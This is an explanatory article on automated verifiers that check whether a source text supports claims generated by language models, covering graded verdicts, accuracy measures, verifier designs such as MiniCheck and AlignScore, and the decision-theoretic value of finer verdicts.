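# Checking generated claims against their sources: how verifiers work, how accurate they are, and what graded verdicts add

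## What a claim-support verifier does and what its verdict can say

A claim-support verifier is a model that takes a claim and a source text and judges whether the source backs the claim. The claim usually comes from a language model, for example as a sentence in a summary or in an answer that a search engine has composed from web pages. Language models write fluent sentences that their sources do not back, and there are too many claims for people to check. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) cites machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words that each contain 26 to 41 separate facts. Developers therefore run a verifier on the model's output. When the verifier judges a sentence unsupported, some systems remove it, some put a warning beside it, and others send it back to the language model for another attempt.

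Most verifiers return one of two verdicts, supported or not supported. Some researchers want more detail, such as how much of the claim the source backs, how likely the verdict is to be right, or which words are at fault. This detail is harder to produce and to test, and it is useless if the person or program that receives the verdict would have acted the same way without it. The practical question is when a finer verdict leads to better decisions about a claim or better revisions of it.

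### Claims, sources and support

A claim is a statement in generated text that someone can check, usually a sentence or part of one. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) audited four search engines and counted every statement about the external world as worth checking, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". They excluded only things such as a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user. A claim also has to be intelligible. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) removed the test sentence "This is not considered overpopulation" because it doesn't make clear what "This" refers to.

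A verifier checks a claim against a source, which is a document or passage. The source supports the claim when it backs everything in the claim. The running example comes from *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to illustrate a verifier of the same name. The claim is "60% of participants significantly improved", and the source is "60% of subjects showed improvement".

Whether a source supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. If the true figure in that study was 40% and the source has it wrong, the plainer claim "60% of participants improved" is false, but the source still supports it. If the improvement really was significant but the investigators published the evidence somewhere else, the original claim is true, but this source still does not support it. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states the usual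 convention that a true claim counts as not supported if it does not follow from the document. This convention is sensible because a verifier can establish whether a reader who opens the source will find the claim there, but deciding whether the source deserves belief takes other evidence.

Much of this work rests on a standard that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues described in 2023, "attributable to identified sources" (AIS). A claim meets the standard if an ordinary hearer would agree with it once the words "according to the source" are put in front. Liu and colleagues, who used AIS for their yes-or-no judgments, add that the hearer should take account of the user's question and the rest of the answer. "According to the source, 60% of participants improved" passes because the subjects and the participants are clearly the same people. It fails if "significantly" is put back, because the source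 gives neither the size of the improvement nor any statistical test of it.

The AIS test relies on a hearer's sense of language rather than formal proof, so competent readers sometimes disagree. Seo and colleagues collected such cases from existing test sets. In some, a number is nearly right, as when the document has 1000.3 and the claim has 1000. Others require outside knowledge, such as that the Red Devils are Manchester United. In others, the document never gives the full name that appears in the claim. The correct verdict in these cases is open to argument, however good the verifier is.

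### Four kinds of output for one claim

A binary verdict on the running example is "not supported". This is correct, and it's enough for some purposes, such as automatically deleting every flagged sentence. But it doesn't show whether the percentage, the group of people or the adverb is unsupported. It also doesn't show whether the source contradicts the claim or just doesn't address it. Tang and colleagues and Seo and colleagues both use the same negative label for these two cases, so a source reporting that only 20% improved would have produced the same output.

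A support level is an ordered label for how much of the claim the source backs. The common scale has three steps, and Liu and colleagues define them for a statement and a web page that it cites:

- Full support: the page backs all of the information in the statement.
- Partial support: the page backs some of the information, while other parts are missing from it or contradicted by it.
- No support: the page backs no part of the statement, for instance because it is irrelevant or contradicts the statement.

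The running claim gets "partial" because the source contains the percentage and the improvement but not the qualifier. Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2024) use the same three levels in *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text*. In their example, which has a larger gap, a cited page confirms that Macquarie Island is the most humid place in Australia, but not that it lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania.

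A verdict of partial support applies to one claim and one source, and the claim may be fully supported once other sources are added. Liu and colleagues describe a sentence that credits cycling with better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol and cites one page for each benefit. Together the pages fully support the sentence, though each supports only part of it. The rule in *MiniCheck* accepts a sentence only if a single document supports all of it, so the cycling sentence would fail unless someone first joined the two pages into one text. A program that deletes every partly supported sentence would delete this one even though it is well cited.

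Three-way labels don't always measure how much of a claim the evidence supports. *ClaimVer* (Dammu, Naidu and colleagues, 2024) sorts claims into attributable, extrapolatory and contradictory, where "extrapolatory" means that the evidence is insufficient to decide. These labels distinguish insufficient evidence from contradiction, which the full-partial-none scale does not, but they have no category for a claim that is half right.

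A confidence is the verifier's probability that its own verdict is right. In the running example, SEVA gives a confidence of 0.85 to its verdict of "not attributable", its term for not supported. If such confidences are well calibrated, about 85 in every 100 verdicts with this confidence will be correct. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a confidence of 0.85 in the negative one means the probability that the source supports the claim is 0.15, not 0.85.

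A structured diagnosis gives the reasons for a verdict. In the output that Yuan and colleagues print, "60% of participants" is matched with "60% of subjects", while "significantly improved" is marked as not found. The output then gives two short reasoning steps, that the percentage matches and that the qualifier is absent. It labels the error "scope inflation", one of six categories that also include entity substitution and fabrication, and suggests removing "significantly". The corrected claim, "60% of participants improved", passes the AIS test. Dammu and colleagues had earlier built a verifier that outputs the exact words of each claim, a label, the relevant evidence and a rationale, but it checks claims against a database of facts, not a document.

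Yuan and colleagues argue that a bare label is inadequate for two kinds of user. An agent (a language model that carries out a task over several steps) has no basis for correcting its own text, and a human operator cannot audit the decision. The point about auditing seems hard to dispute, but the point about correction is weaker than the example suggests. The source is only five words long, so a capable model that received only "not supported" could compare the two sentences and find the stray adverb itself. The diagnosis should matter more when the source runs to many pages or the claim has many parts. But a wrong diagnosis can also do harm that a bare label cannot, by directing the repair to the wrong words.

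### Degree and confidence

Support levels and confidences often both appear as numbers between 0 and 1, and it is easy to treat one as the other. A sentence that Tang and colleagues take apart shows the difference. It comes from a summary of a broadcast, and reports that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control, while experts disagree. It contains four atomic claims, that is, claims that each state a single fact:

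1. Some airlines regard the weather as beyond their control.
2. Some airlines regard labour problems as beyond their control.
3. Experts disagree about the weather.
4. Experts disagree about labour problems.

In the broadcast, the critic of the airlines concedes the point about the weather and disputes only the one about labour problems. The source supports three of the sentence's four parts, so the sentence is 75% supported. The probability that it is fully supported is near zero, because the source plainly doesn't support the part about labour problems. A good verifier should return "not supported" with a confidence close to 1.

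Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the source backs part *i* of a claim. The expected share of the claim that the source backs is the average of the *p*ᵢ. If the parts are independent, the probability of full support is their product. The airline sentence has values of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.02, so the average is 0.75 and the product is 0.02. If the source were instead unclear on all four parts of a claim, with a probability of 0.75 for each, the average would still be 0.75 but the product would be 0.32. Both claims should get the verdict "not supported", with a confidence of 0.98 for the airline sentence and 0.68 for the other claim. The airline sentence needs an edit to one identifiable part, whereas the other claim needs a second opinion before anyone edits it.

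A verifier can also be very uncertain when partial support is hardly possible. If the document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000, there is a single fact that the source either supports or doesn't. The verifier may reasonably assign a probability of one half that the source supports the claim, but this doesn't mean the claim is half supported.

Percentages of support also depend on how the claim is divided. In the running example, the source supports half of the claim if the parts are "60% improved" and "the improvement was significant", but three quarters if the figure, the group, the improvement and the qualifier are counted separately. The label "partial" applies either way, which is a good reason to prefer a few ordered levels to a percentage.

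Published scores sometimes mix the degree of support with the probability that a claim is supported. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) rates the degree to which evidence supports or refutes claims in Wikipedia, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 1 is full support and 0 is none. It then combines the scores of a sentence's atomic claims in two ways, by mean and by product. The mean suits degrees, but the product makes sense only for probabilities. If two claims each score 0.5, the product gives their sentence 0.25, although the source backs half of it. Dammu and colleagues compute an overall score partly from how closely the evidence matches each claim, and suggest that this match can also stand in for the confidence of the prediction. That may work in practice, but someone who sees only a middling final score cannot tell whether the evidence was incomplete or the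 verifier had low confidence.

### Measures of accuracy

To test a verifier, researchers run it on claims that people have labelled and compare its verdicts with their labels. The choice of measure matters. The table below uses invented counts for three imaginary verifiers, each run on the same 100 claims, of which people labelled 80 as supported and 20 as unsupported.

| Verifier | Supported claims passed (of 80) | Unsupported claims flagged (of 20) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 | Cohen's kappa |
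|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 76 | 10 | 86% | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Strict | 52 | 16 | 68% | 72.5% | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Passes everything | 80 | 0 | 80% | 50% | 0.44 | 0 |

Plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. It favors the verifier that passes everything, which is right 80% of the time without checking any claims. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging the share of supported claims that a verifier passes and the share of unsupported claims that it flags. These shares are 95% and 50% for the lenient verifier and 65% and 80% for the strict one, so both average 72.5%.

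The tied verifiers make very different errors. The lenient one passes 10 unsupported claims and wrongly flags 4 supported ones, while the strict one passes 4 and wrongly flags 28. In a test on 495 labelled claims, do Rosario and Atef found a real case of this. A small commercial decision model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 73.3% and 73.8% averaged over eleven datasets, but the small model passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims and GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1%. That gap is serious for a component meant to stop unsupported claims.

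Macro F1 accounts for how many of a verifier's flags are correct. For one label, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (of the claims given the label, the share that should have it) and recall (of the claims that should have the label, the share given it). The lenient verifier flags 14 claims, 10 of them correctly, so for "not supported" its precision is 71%, its recall is 50% and its F1 is 0.59. Its F1 for "supported" is 0.92, and the average of the two F1 scores gives a macro F1 of 0.75. The strict verifier scores lower because only 16 of its 44 flags are correct.

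Cohen's kappa measures how much two judges agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. People marked 80% of the claims as supported, and the lenient verifier passed 86%. Two judges who labelled claims at random in those proportions would agree on 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.14 of them, or 71.6%. The people and the verifier actually agreed on 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), about 0.51. Kappa is also useful for comparing two human labellers, since it does not assume that either is right.

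All of these measures apply to finished verdicts. Most verifiers first produce a verifier score, a raw number that becomes "supported" if it exceeds some threshold, often 0.5. The lenient and strict verifiers in the table could be one model with two thresholds. ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn supported claim gets a higher score than a randomly drawn unsupported one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. According to Do Rosario and Atef, ROC-AUC can also measure how well a verifier's confidence separates its correct verdicts from its wrong ones. A model may do well on the claims and poorly on its own errors, and only the result on errors shows whether its confidence helps decide which verdicts to double-check.

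Zhang and colleagues calculate ROC-AUC for each pair of their three support levels (full against none, full against partial, partial against none) and average the results. This is reasonable for a score meant to measure degree of support, but some of the scores they test are probabilities from models trained to give a yes-or-no answer. A yes-or-no verifier that made no mistakes would assign a probability of full support near zero to both partly supported and wholly unsupported claims, so its scores might distinguish the two no better than chance.

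## How verifiers are built

The meaning of a verifier's score depends on the verifier's design. Designs differ mainly in how they split the claim and the source, what their training examples look like, and whether the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

### Entailment models

The earliest of these designs reuse a standard task in language research, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The verifier uses the source as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis, and treats "entails" as a verdict that the source supports the claim.

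*RARR* (2022) describes AutoAIS, an automatic version of the AIS test. A program splits the generated text into sentences, and one model rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. A second model, fine-tuned from the language model T5, then takes the evidence and the rewritten sentence as input and outputs "1" if the evidence entails the sentence and "0" if it doesn't. The verifier score is the probability that the second model assigns to "1".

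Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, averaged AutoAIS's 1s and 0s over whole test sets and found that the averages correlated strongly with human ratings of the same systems. They recommend AutoAIS during development and keep human ratings as the final measure. That caution is reasonable, because an average can be about right while many single verdicts are wrong. *ExpertQA* (2023) compared AutoAIS with human judgments claim by claim, on answers to expert-written questions. AutoAIS seldom accepted a claim that people had rejected, but it rejected many that they had accepted.

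*Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) tested the probability of "1" as a graded verdict by averaging the probabilities over all the sentences of an output, instead of averaging the 1s and 0s. The averaged probabilities correlated significantly worse with human annotations than the averaged 1s and 0s did, as would be expected if the probability measures confidence and not degree of support.

### Cutting up the source

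NLI models learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, and they do badly on long documents. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, give the example of a document of four sentences and a summary of three, the last of which has no support. An NLI model that read both texts whole put the probability of entailment at 0.91. SummaC instead runs the model on every pair of sentences:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
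|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The method keeps the highest score in each column, since one good piece of evidence is enough, and averages the three to get 0.67. Without the third summary sentence, the average would be 0.985. Because one spurious high score can distort the maximum, Laban and colleagues also built a version with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores in each column.

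The average of 0.67 happens to match the share of the summary that the document supports, but it would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though a third of the summary is unsupported. The column maxima are more useful than their average because they show which sentence is unsupported. The method can also miss support that depends on reading two document sentences together, because neither gets a high score alone.

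AlignScore, a system from 2023, uses larger pieces. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes how it works. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) and the text being checked into sentences. A model then computes the probability that each sentence is "aligned" with each chunk. AlignScore takes the highest probability for each sentence and averages these across the sentences. Its developers trained the model on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including question answering and paraphrase.

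Despite its many training examples, AlignScore makes some odd errors. Given a source that puts the Blue Ridge Mountains at about 2,000 feet, it scores a claim of "2,000 ft" at 0.98 and a claim of "2000 ft" at 0.02. It also gives 0.97 to a claim that misspells Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Wang and colleagues found mislabelled examples in its training data. The question-answering data contained only right answers, so AlignScore's developers had used a model to generate wrong ones, many of which were close or identical to the right answer. Wang and colleagues cleaned the data, kept about a tenth of it, and added examples with altered names and numbers. Their retrained model scores "2000 ft" at 0.86 and "Mari Louze" at 0.44, and it beats AlignScore on average across four benchmarks. Making negative examples carefully therefore seems to matter more for a verifier than having a large number of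 them.

### MiniCheck and its synthetic errors

About two fifths of MiniCheck's training examples are synthetic, meaning its developers made them with the help of language models. In some, the document supports the claim, and in others it does not. The examples target two weaknesses of earlier verifiers, which tended to overlook one fact among several and to miss support spread over several sentences. One of the two procedures in *MiniCheck* starts from a claim, such as the invented example "The clinic opened in 2015 and has vaccinated children since then", and builds documents around it.

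1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts: the clinic opened in 2015, and it has vaccinated children since 2015.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the opening date these might be "The clinic opened a year after the bridge" and "The bridge dates from 2014".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that conveys all of these sentences without drawing the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
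4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out, for instance the date of the bridge. The opening date now lacks support, so the whole claim does too. GPT-4 checks that the remaining material doesn't support the missing fact by some other route, and the researchers discard the example if it does.
5. The researchers pair the documents with smaller claims that they make from subsets of the facts. The document without the date of the bridge still supports "The clinic has vaccinated children since 2015".

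The model learns from sets of examples that look almost the same but have different labels. One document supports the full claim, while a second, which lacks one sentence of the first, supports only part of it. A model that judged by topic or shared words would give the same verdict each time and get some of these examples wrong. To get them all right, it has to check each fact and combine information from different sentences.

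The other procedure starts from human-written documents, so that the training texts resemble real ones. The researchers cut a document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence. They then delete a chunk's sentences one at a time, each time relabelling which facts in the summary the chunk still supports. They also pair each summary with the other two chunks, which may support some of it indirectly.

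The two procedures yielded about 14,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 from ANLI, an existing NLI collection, choosing ones that earlier entailment models had got wrong. They then fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model with 770 million parameters, on the combined set. The resulting verifier reads a document and a whole sentence and produces a score between 0 and 1, where a score above 0.5 means "supported". They observe that most verifiers give scores close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold slightly changes little. For the same reason, the raw score is a poor measure of how strongly the document supports the sentence.

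MiniCheck is nearly as accurate as GPT-4 and much cheaper. Checking a test set of 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4 at the prices of the time. But MiniCheck's output doesn't include reasons or show which part of a sentence failed. Its training labels also depend on GPT-4's judgments of whether a source supports a claim, so it may have inherited some of GPT-4's errors.

### Prompted general models

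A developer can also skip the training and give a general language model an instruction, the source and the claim. The model replies in text, so the developer gets a score only by reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Bouke (2026) does this with a 14-billion-parameter judge in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*. The prompt can also ask for three support levels, but the model may not apply them consistently.

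The wording of the prompt makes a large difference to a verifier's accuracy. In *If We May De-Presuppose*, Roy Dipta and Ferraro (2025) tried three prompts for the same task. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, balanced accuracy ranged from 73.4% to 80.7%, a gap as large as many reported differences between models.

General models usually check claims more accurately when the prompt includes worked examples. Seo and colleagues wrote nine examples with short reasoning, three each for claims that the source supports, fails to support and contradicts. Adding them improved all but one of the twelve general models tested. GPT-4o's macro F1 rose from 83.3 to 87.3, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B's from 67.2 to 73.9. The choice of examples made little difference for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine. Seo and colleagues suspect that examples convey borderline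 cases that are hard to cover in an instruction. Many earlier comparisons gave general models no examples, so they probably made specialised verifiers look better than they were.

### Verifiers that reason first

MiniCheck answers directly, and Seo and colleagues found that its later 7-billion-parameter version did badly on claims that take several steps of inference. They built ClearCheck to close this gap. To make training data, they have a language model extract a fact from a Wikipedia page, ask a question about it, and answer the question from another page. For example, the model extracts from the page on computers the fact that computers execute programs, asks what a program is, and answers from the page on computer programs. After several rounds, it has a chain of facts, each with its supporting pages, and writes a statement that depends on all of them. To make a statement unsupported,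 they remove some of the pages or change a detail.

Seo and colleagues combined 25,200 of these examples with 57,000 from ANLI and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them to make ClearCheck. For each example, a larger model supplied two target outputs, a bare verdict and a verdict after written reasoning, so ClearCheck can answer either way. Its macro F1 is 83.8 in both modes, compared with 80.9 for a version trained only on bare verdicts. Learning to reason apparently improved the model even when it answered without reasoning, but writing out the reasoning during a check did not raise its score. A person can still read that reasoning to find the mistake.

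*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a far larger effect in a smaller model. The model, a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, writes a short rationale and then a verdict. Its training data came from the development portion of the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, which the MiniCheck researchers had assembled. GPT-4o-mini wrote reasoning and a verdict for 30,400 examples, and Rao and colleagues kept the 24,100 in which its verdict matched the human label. To isolate the effect of reasoning, they trained a second model on the same examples with the reasoning removed.

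| Version of the 1B model | Balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| Untuned, answers directly | 55.7% |
| Untuned, told to reason first | 51.4% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.5% |
| Trained on reasoning and verdicts | 78.1% |

Telling the untuned model to reason made it worse, so the gain came from training on good examples of reasoning. But the drop from 78.1% to 57.5% when the model was trained on verdicts alone probably overstates what reasoning contributes. Verdict-only training barely improved this model, although versions of MiniCheck about a third of its size were trained the same way and scored above 72% on an earlier form of the benchmark. The verdict-only model also scored 21.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where giving the same verdict every time would score 50%. Either it systematically reversed its verdicts or, more plausibly, many of its outputs contained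 no usable verdict. It was trained with the same settings as the reasoning model, and these may not have suited one-word answers.

The comparison with other verifiers on SciFact also looks doubtful. Rao and colleagues report a score of exactly 50.0% for MiniCheck's 7B version, while Seo and colleagues measured a macro F1 of 89.8 for it on a small selection of SciFact claims. A verifier that gave every claim the same verdict could not reach 89.8, so the 50.0% may come from how Rao and colleagues ran the model.

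Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's outputs by length and found that verdicts were most accurate with rationales of medium length. With very short rationales, ThinknCheck tended to accept claims that merely repeated the source's words, and with very long ones it tended to reject claims that the source supported. Harder claims also get longer rationales, so length may not cause the difference in accuracy. SEVA, the verifier from the running example about 60% of participants, goes beyond free-form reasoning by producing a structured diagnosis.

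### Splitting a sentence into atomic claims

All of these verifiers can check a whole sentence at once. Another design splits the sentence into atomic claims and checks each one separately. Suppose the source reads "The clinic opened in 2015. It began vaccinating children in 2019", and the claim is again "The clinic opened in 2015 and has vaccinated children since then". The scores below are invented.

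A whole-sentence verifier processes the source and the sentence together and computes one score. A score of 0.04, for example, is below the threshold of 0.5, so the verdict is "not supported". Even when this verdict is right, it doesn't show what is wrong with the sentence.

A splitting verifier first has a language model break the sentence into two claims, "The clinic opened in 2015" and "The clinic has vaccinated children since 2015". It then scores each claim against the source. If the scores are, say, 0.98 and 0.03, the first claim passes the threshold and the second fails. Under the usual rule, a sentence passes only if all its parts do, so the verdict is again "not supported". But the output now also identifies the faulty part, and the sentence can be labeled "partial". Splitting takes three model calls instead of one.

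Now suppose the splitting model writes the second part as "The clinic has vaccinated children". The source supports this, so both parts pass and the verifier wrongly accepts the sentence. The checking step can't correct this splitting error because it never reads the original sentence. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) describes the underlying conflict between isolating a fact and keeping its context. Its remedy is to keep the evidence found for each part and score it again against the full claim.

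Splitting can lose other things besides dates:

- **Presuppositions.** Roy Dipta and Ferraro give the claim "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". A verifier that turns this into the question of which Bollywood film won takes for granted that there were Oscars in 1928, though the first ceremony was in 1929. Their method first asks whether the awards existed. Even so, its questions covered only about 89% of the atomic claims that WiCE lists, so roughly one in nine escaped an explicit check.
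- **Implications.** "She took the medicine and fell ill" implies an order of events. A source that has her falling ill first and then taking the medicine supports both halves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, warns that a split may preserve truth without preserving what a reader would infer. It found no criterion in the work it surveyed that would guarantee even the preservation of truth.
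- **Parts that stay joined.** The splitting model may leave a compound claim whole. In its error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that verifiers then tended to accept the compound on evidence for only some of it.

Splitting a sentence into atomic claims also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence with four claims passes with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the false alarm rate for such sentences is about 19%. But each claim is simpler than the whole sentence and should be easier to judge, so the net effect depends on the verifier.

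Splitting sentences into separate facts has small measured effects on accuracy, in both directions. In the tests in *MiniCheck*, it raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and AlignScore's by 1.1, but lowered that of the Flan-T5 version of MiniCheck by 1.4, perhaps because MiniCheck's training had already taught it to check each fact. Splitting also raised the cost of GPT-4 from $107 to $212. Rewriting sentences to stand alone, the other common preparation, didn't help either, although Tang and colleagues think it remains necessary when a system must first search for the source. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that splitting helps only if each part comes with its own matching evidence and gets a reliable label. There is little reason to pay for splitting when only a yes or no is needed. The main reason to split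 is to locate the error, which requires a split that keeps the meaning of the sentence.

### Sensitivity to context

Bouke's method needs no trained verifier. It relies on the fact that a language model can compute how probable a given sentence is, token by token. If a sentence draws on the source, it should become less probable when the source is taken away. If the sentence came from nowhere in particular, removing the source should change little. The score for a sentence is the average over its tokens of

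log *p*(token | source and preceding text) − log *p*(token | preceding text alone).

If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the source and 0.1 without it, the score is log 5, or about 1.6. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, the score is only 0.07, and the method flags the sentence. The method uses labelled data only to set the threshold. A longer version also removes one chunk of the source at a time and returns the chunk whose removal lowers the probability most. Three annotators checked the returned chunks for 120 supported sentences and found that 82.5% of the chunks fully or partly supported their sentence.

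RAGTruth is a set of generated answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. On this set, the short version of the method reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.72 to 0.75, depending on which language model computes the probabilities, while the prompted 14B judge reaches 0.85. With its smallest model, the method uses about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. MiniCheck reaches 0.83 and uses less than twice as much computation as the method does with that model, so the new method is attractive mainly where no suitable trained verifier exists.

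The method's score measures how much a sentence depends on the source, which only roughly indicates whether the source supports it. A sentence on the same topic as the source can depend on it and still be wrong. A supported sentence may score low if the model could have produced the fact without the source. The method does worst on short factual answers, with a ROC-AUC of 0.60. In the chunk-by-chunk version, a fact that the source gives twice can also look unsupported, because removing either passage leaves the other.

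### Verifiers that search for evidence

The verifiers described so far take the source as given. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, argue that this is too narrow for the long research reports that AI agents now write. Many sentences in such reports have no citation because they combine several documents, and a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Their verifier, DeepFact-Eval, therefore searches the literature itself. It reads the whole report to understand the claim, writes varied search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then queries each document with detailed questions, because summaries omit technical distinctions that a claim often depends on. If the evidence is still insufficient and the budget allows, it searches again. Otherwise it returns a verdict of "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory" with a rationale.

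DeepFact-Eval checks whether the literature as a whole supports a claim, which is closer to checking whether the claim is true than whether a single source supports it. Huang and colleagues chose not to split sentences, to avoid the noise of imperfect splits, and a sentence with one inconclusive part counts as inconclusive. For scoring, they merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory", so the published accuracy is for a binary verdict. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, each claim costs $1.16 to check, well over a hundred times what GPT-4 cost per claim in the MiniCheck test. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts this to $0.21 but lowers accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

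*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the number of searches instead. A single model extracts the claims from a whole answer, groups those about the same entity, and gives each claim a high, medium or low confidence. If all the claims in a group have high confidence, the model judges them without searching. Otherwise it runs a targeted search, condenses the results into a short memo, and uses the memo to judge every claim in the group. EAVer averages about 3 searches per answer, compared with almost 16 for the earlier system that used the fewest. All its final verdicts are binary.

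To train it, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the correct labels and had it demonstrate the whole procedure with live searches. They kept 1,447 demonstrations that passed checks, including one for leaked labels. Training reduced the share of unsupported claims that the underlying 8B model accepted in one test set from 89% to 42%, which is still high for a verifier. An optional further stage uses 794 pairs of demonstrations that are identical except for corrected verdicts. It reduced wrong acceptances in all three models they tried it on.

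When EAVer judges a high-confidence claim without searching, "supported" means only that the claim agrees with what the model learned in training. These verdicts were still the most accurate, at 85%, followed by those on low-confidence claims at 80% and medium-confidence claims at 67%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that claims with rare names lead to precise searches, while half-familiar claims lead to broad searches and misleading pages. In their example, a search on the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 turns up both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922. A developer who sent only the low-confidence claims to a human reviewer would miss the group with the highest error rate.

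## What theory says a graded verdict is worth

One can measure the value of a finer verdict by comparing the best decisions it allows with the best decisions a simpler verdict allows.

### Three actions and their costs

Suppose that a program can keep, delete or revise each claim. Keeping an unsupported claim costs 10, because it misleads readers. Deleting a supported claim costs 2, because readers lose something useful. A revision costs 1 and always works, so the source supports the claim afterwards. If *p* is the probability that the source supports the claim as it stands, the expected costs are:

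- keep: 10(1 − *p*)
- delete: 2*p*
- revise: 1

The program should take the action with the lowest expected cost, which is the general rule for classification in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Deleting is better than revising when 2*p* < 1, so the program deletes claims with *p* below 0.5. Keeping is better than revising when 10(1 − *p*) < 1, so it keeps claims with *p* above 0.9. It revises the claims in between.

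A program that can't revise only has to compare 10(1 − *p*) with 2*p*, so it should keep a claim when *p* exceeds 10/12, or about 0.83. A verifier with its threshold at 10/12 could then return just yes or no, and the program would lose nothing.

The table gives the total cost of the best policy for 300 hypothetical claims, of which 100 have a *p* of 0.2, 100 have 0.7 and 100 have 0.95.

| What the program receives | It can keep or delete | It can keep, revise or delete |
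|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 370 | 300 |
| Binary verdict, threshold 10/12 | 230 | 230 |
| The value of *p* | 230 | 190 |

The binary verdict puts the claims at 0.2 and 0.7 into one group. Deleting the whole group gives a loss of 180 and revising it gives a loss of 200, so the program deletes it and gains nothing from being able to revise. Given *p* for each claim, the program can delete the first hundred claims, revise the second hundred and keep the third. A binary verdict with a threshold of 0.5 doesn't solve this, since the total loss is then 240.

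The program could reach 190 with just three labels, one for each action, instead of the exact value of *p*. More detail becomes useful when the penalties for errors vary. If the penalty for keeping an unsupported claim is 100, as it might be in medical advice, the threshold for a program that can't revise rises to 0.98. If the penalty is 1, the threshold falls to 0.33. Users with different penalties can apply their own thresholds to a probability, but a binary verdict has one threshold built in.

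The advantage of a graded verdict also depends on how often revisions work. Suppose revising an unsupported claim succeeds with probability *r*, a failed revision leaves the claim unsupported, and revising a supported claim does no harm. The expected loss from revising is then 1 + 10(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, revising is the best choice only when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.875. If *r* is 0.6 or less, revising is never better than both alternatives, and a binary verdict is again enough.

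Support levels are useful for a different reason than the confidence grades discussed so far. The source backs three of the four parts of the airline sentence, but the sentence has a *p* of about 0.02, so the policy deletes it. That is the right decision only if deleting an unsupported claim carries no loss. If deleting a partly supported claim carries a loss of 1.5, because readers no longer see its good parts, the program should revise such claims and delete only the ones with no support. A binary verdict can't separate partly supported claims from those with no support, even when the verifier is certain of the verdict.

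### Blackwell's theorem

David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) calls anything that provides evidence about an unknown state an experiment. Here the unknown state is whether the source supports the claim, and the evidence, or signal, is the verdict. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person can attain with it any expected losses that are attainable with the other. Blackwell showed that a finer signal is more informative than a coarser one in this sense whenever someone could produce the coarser signal from the finer one, by merging its values or randomising between them, without learning anything more about the true state. As QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains, a person with the finer signal can always ignore the extra detail and act as they would have acted on the coarser one.

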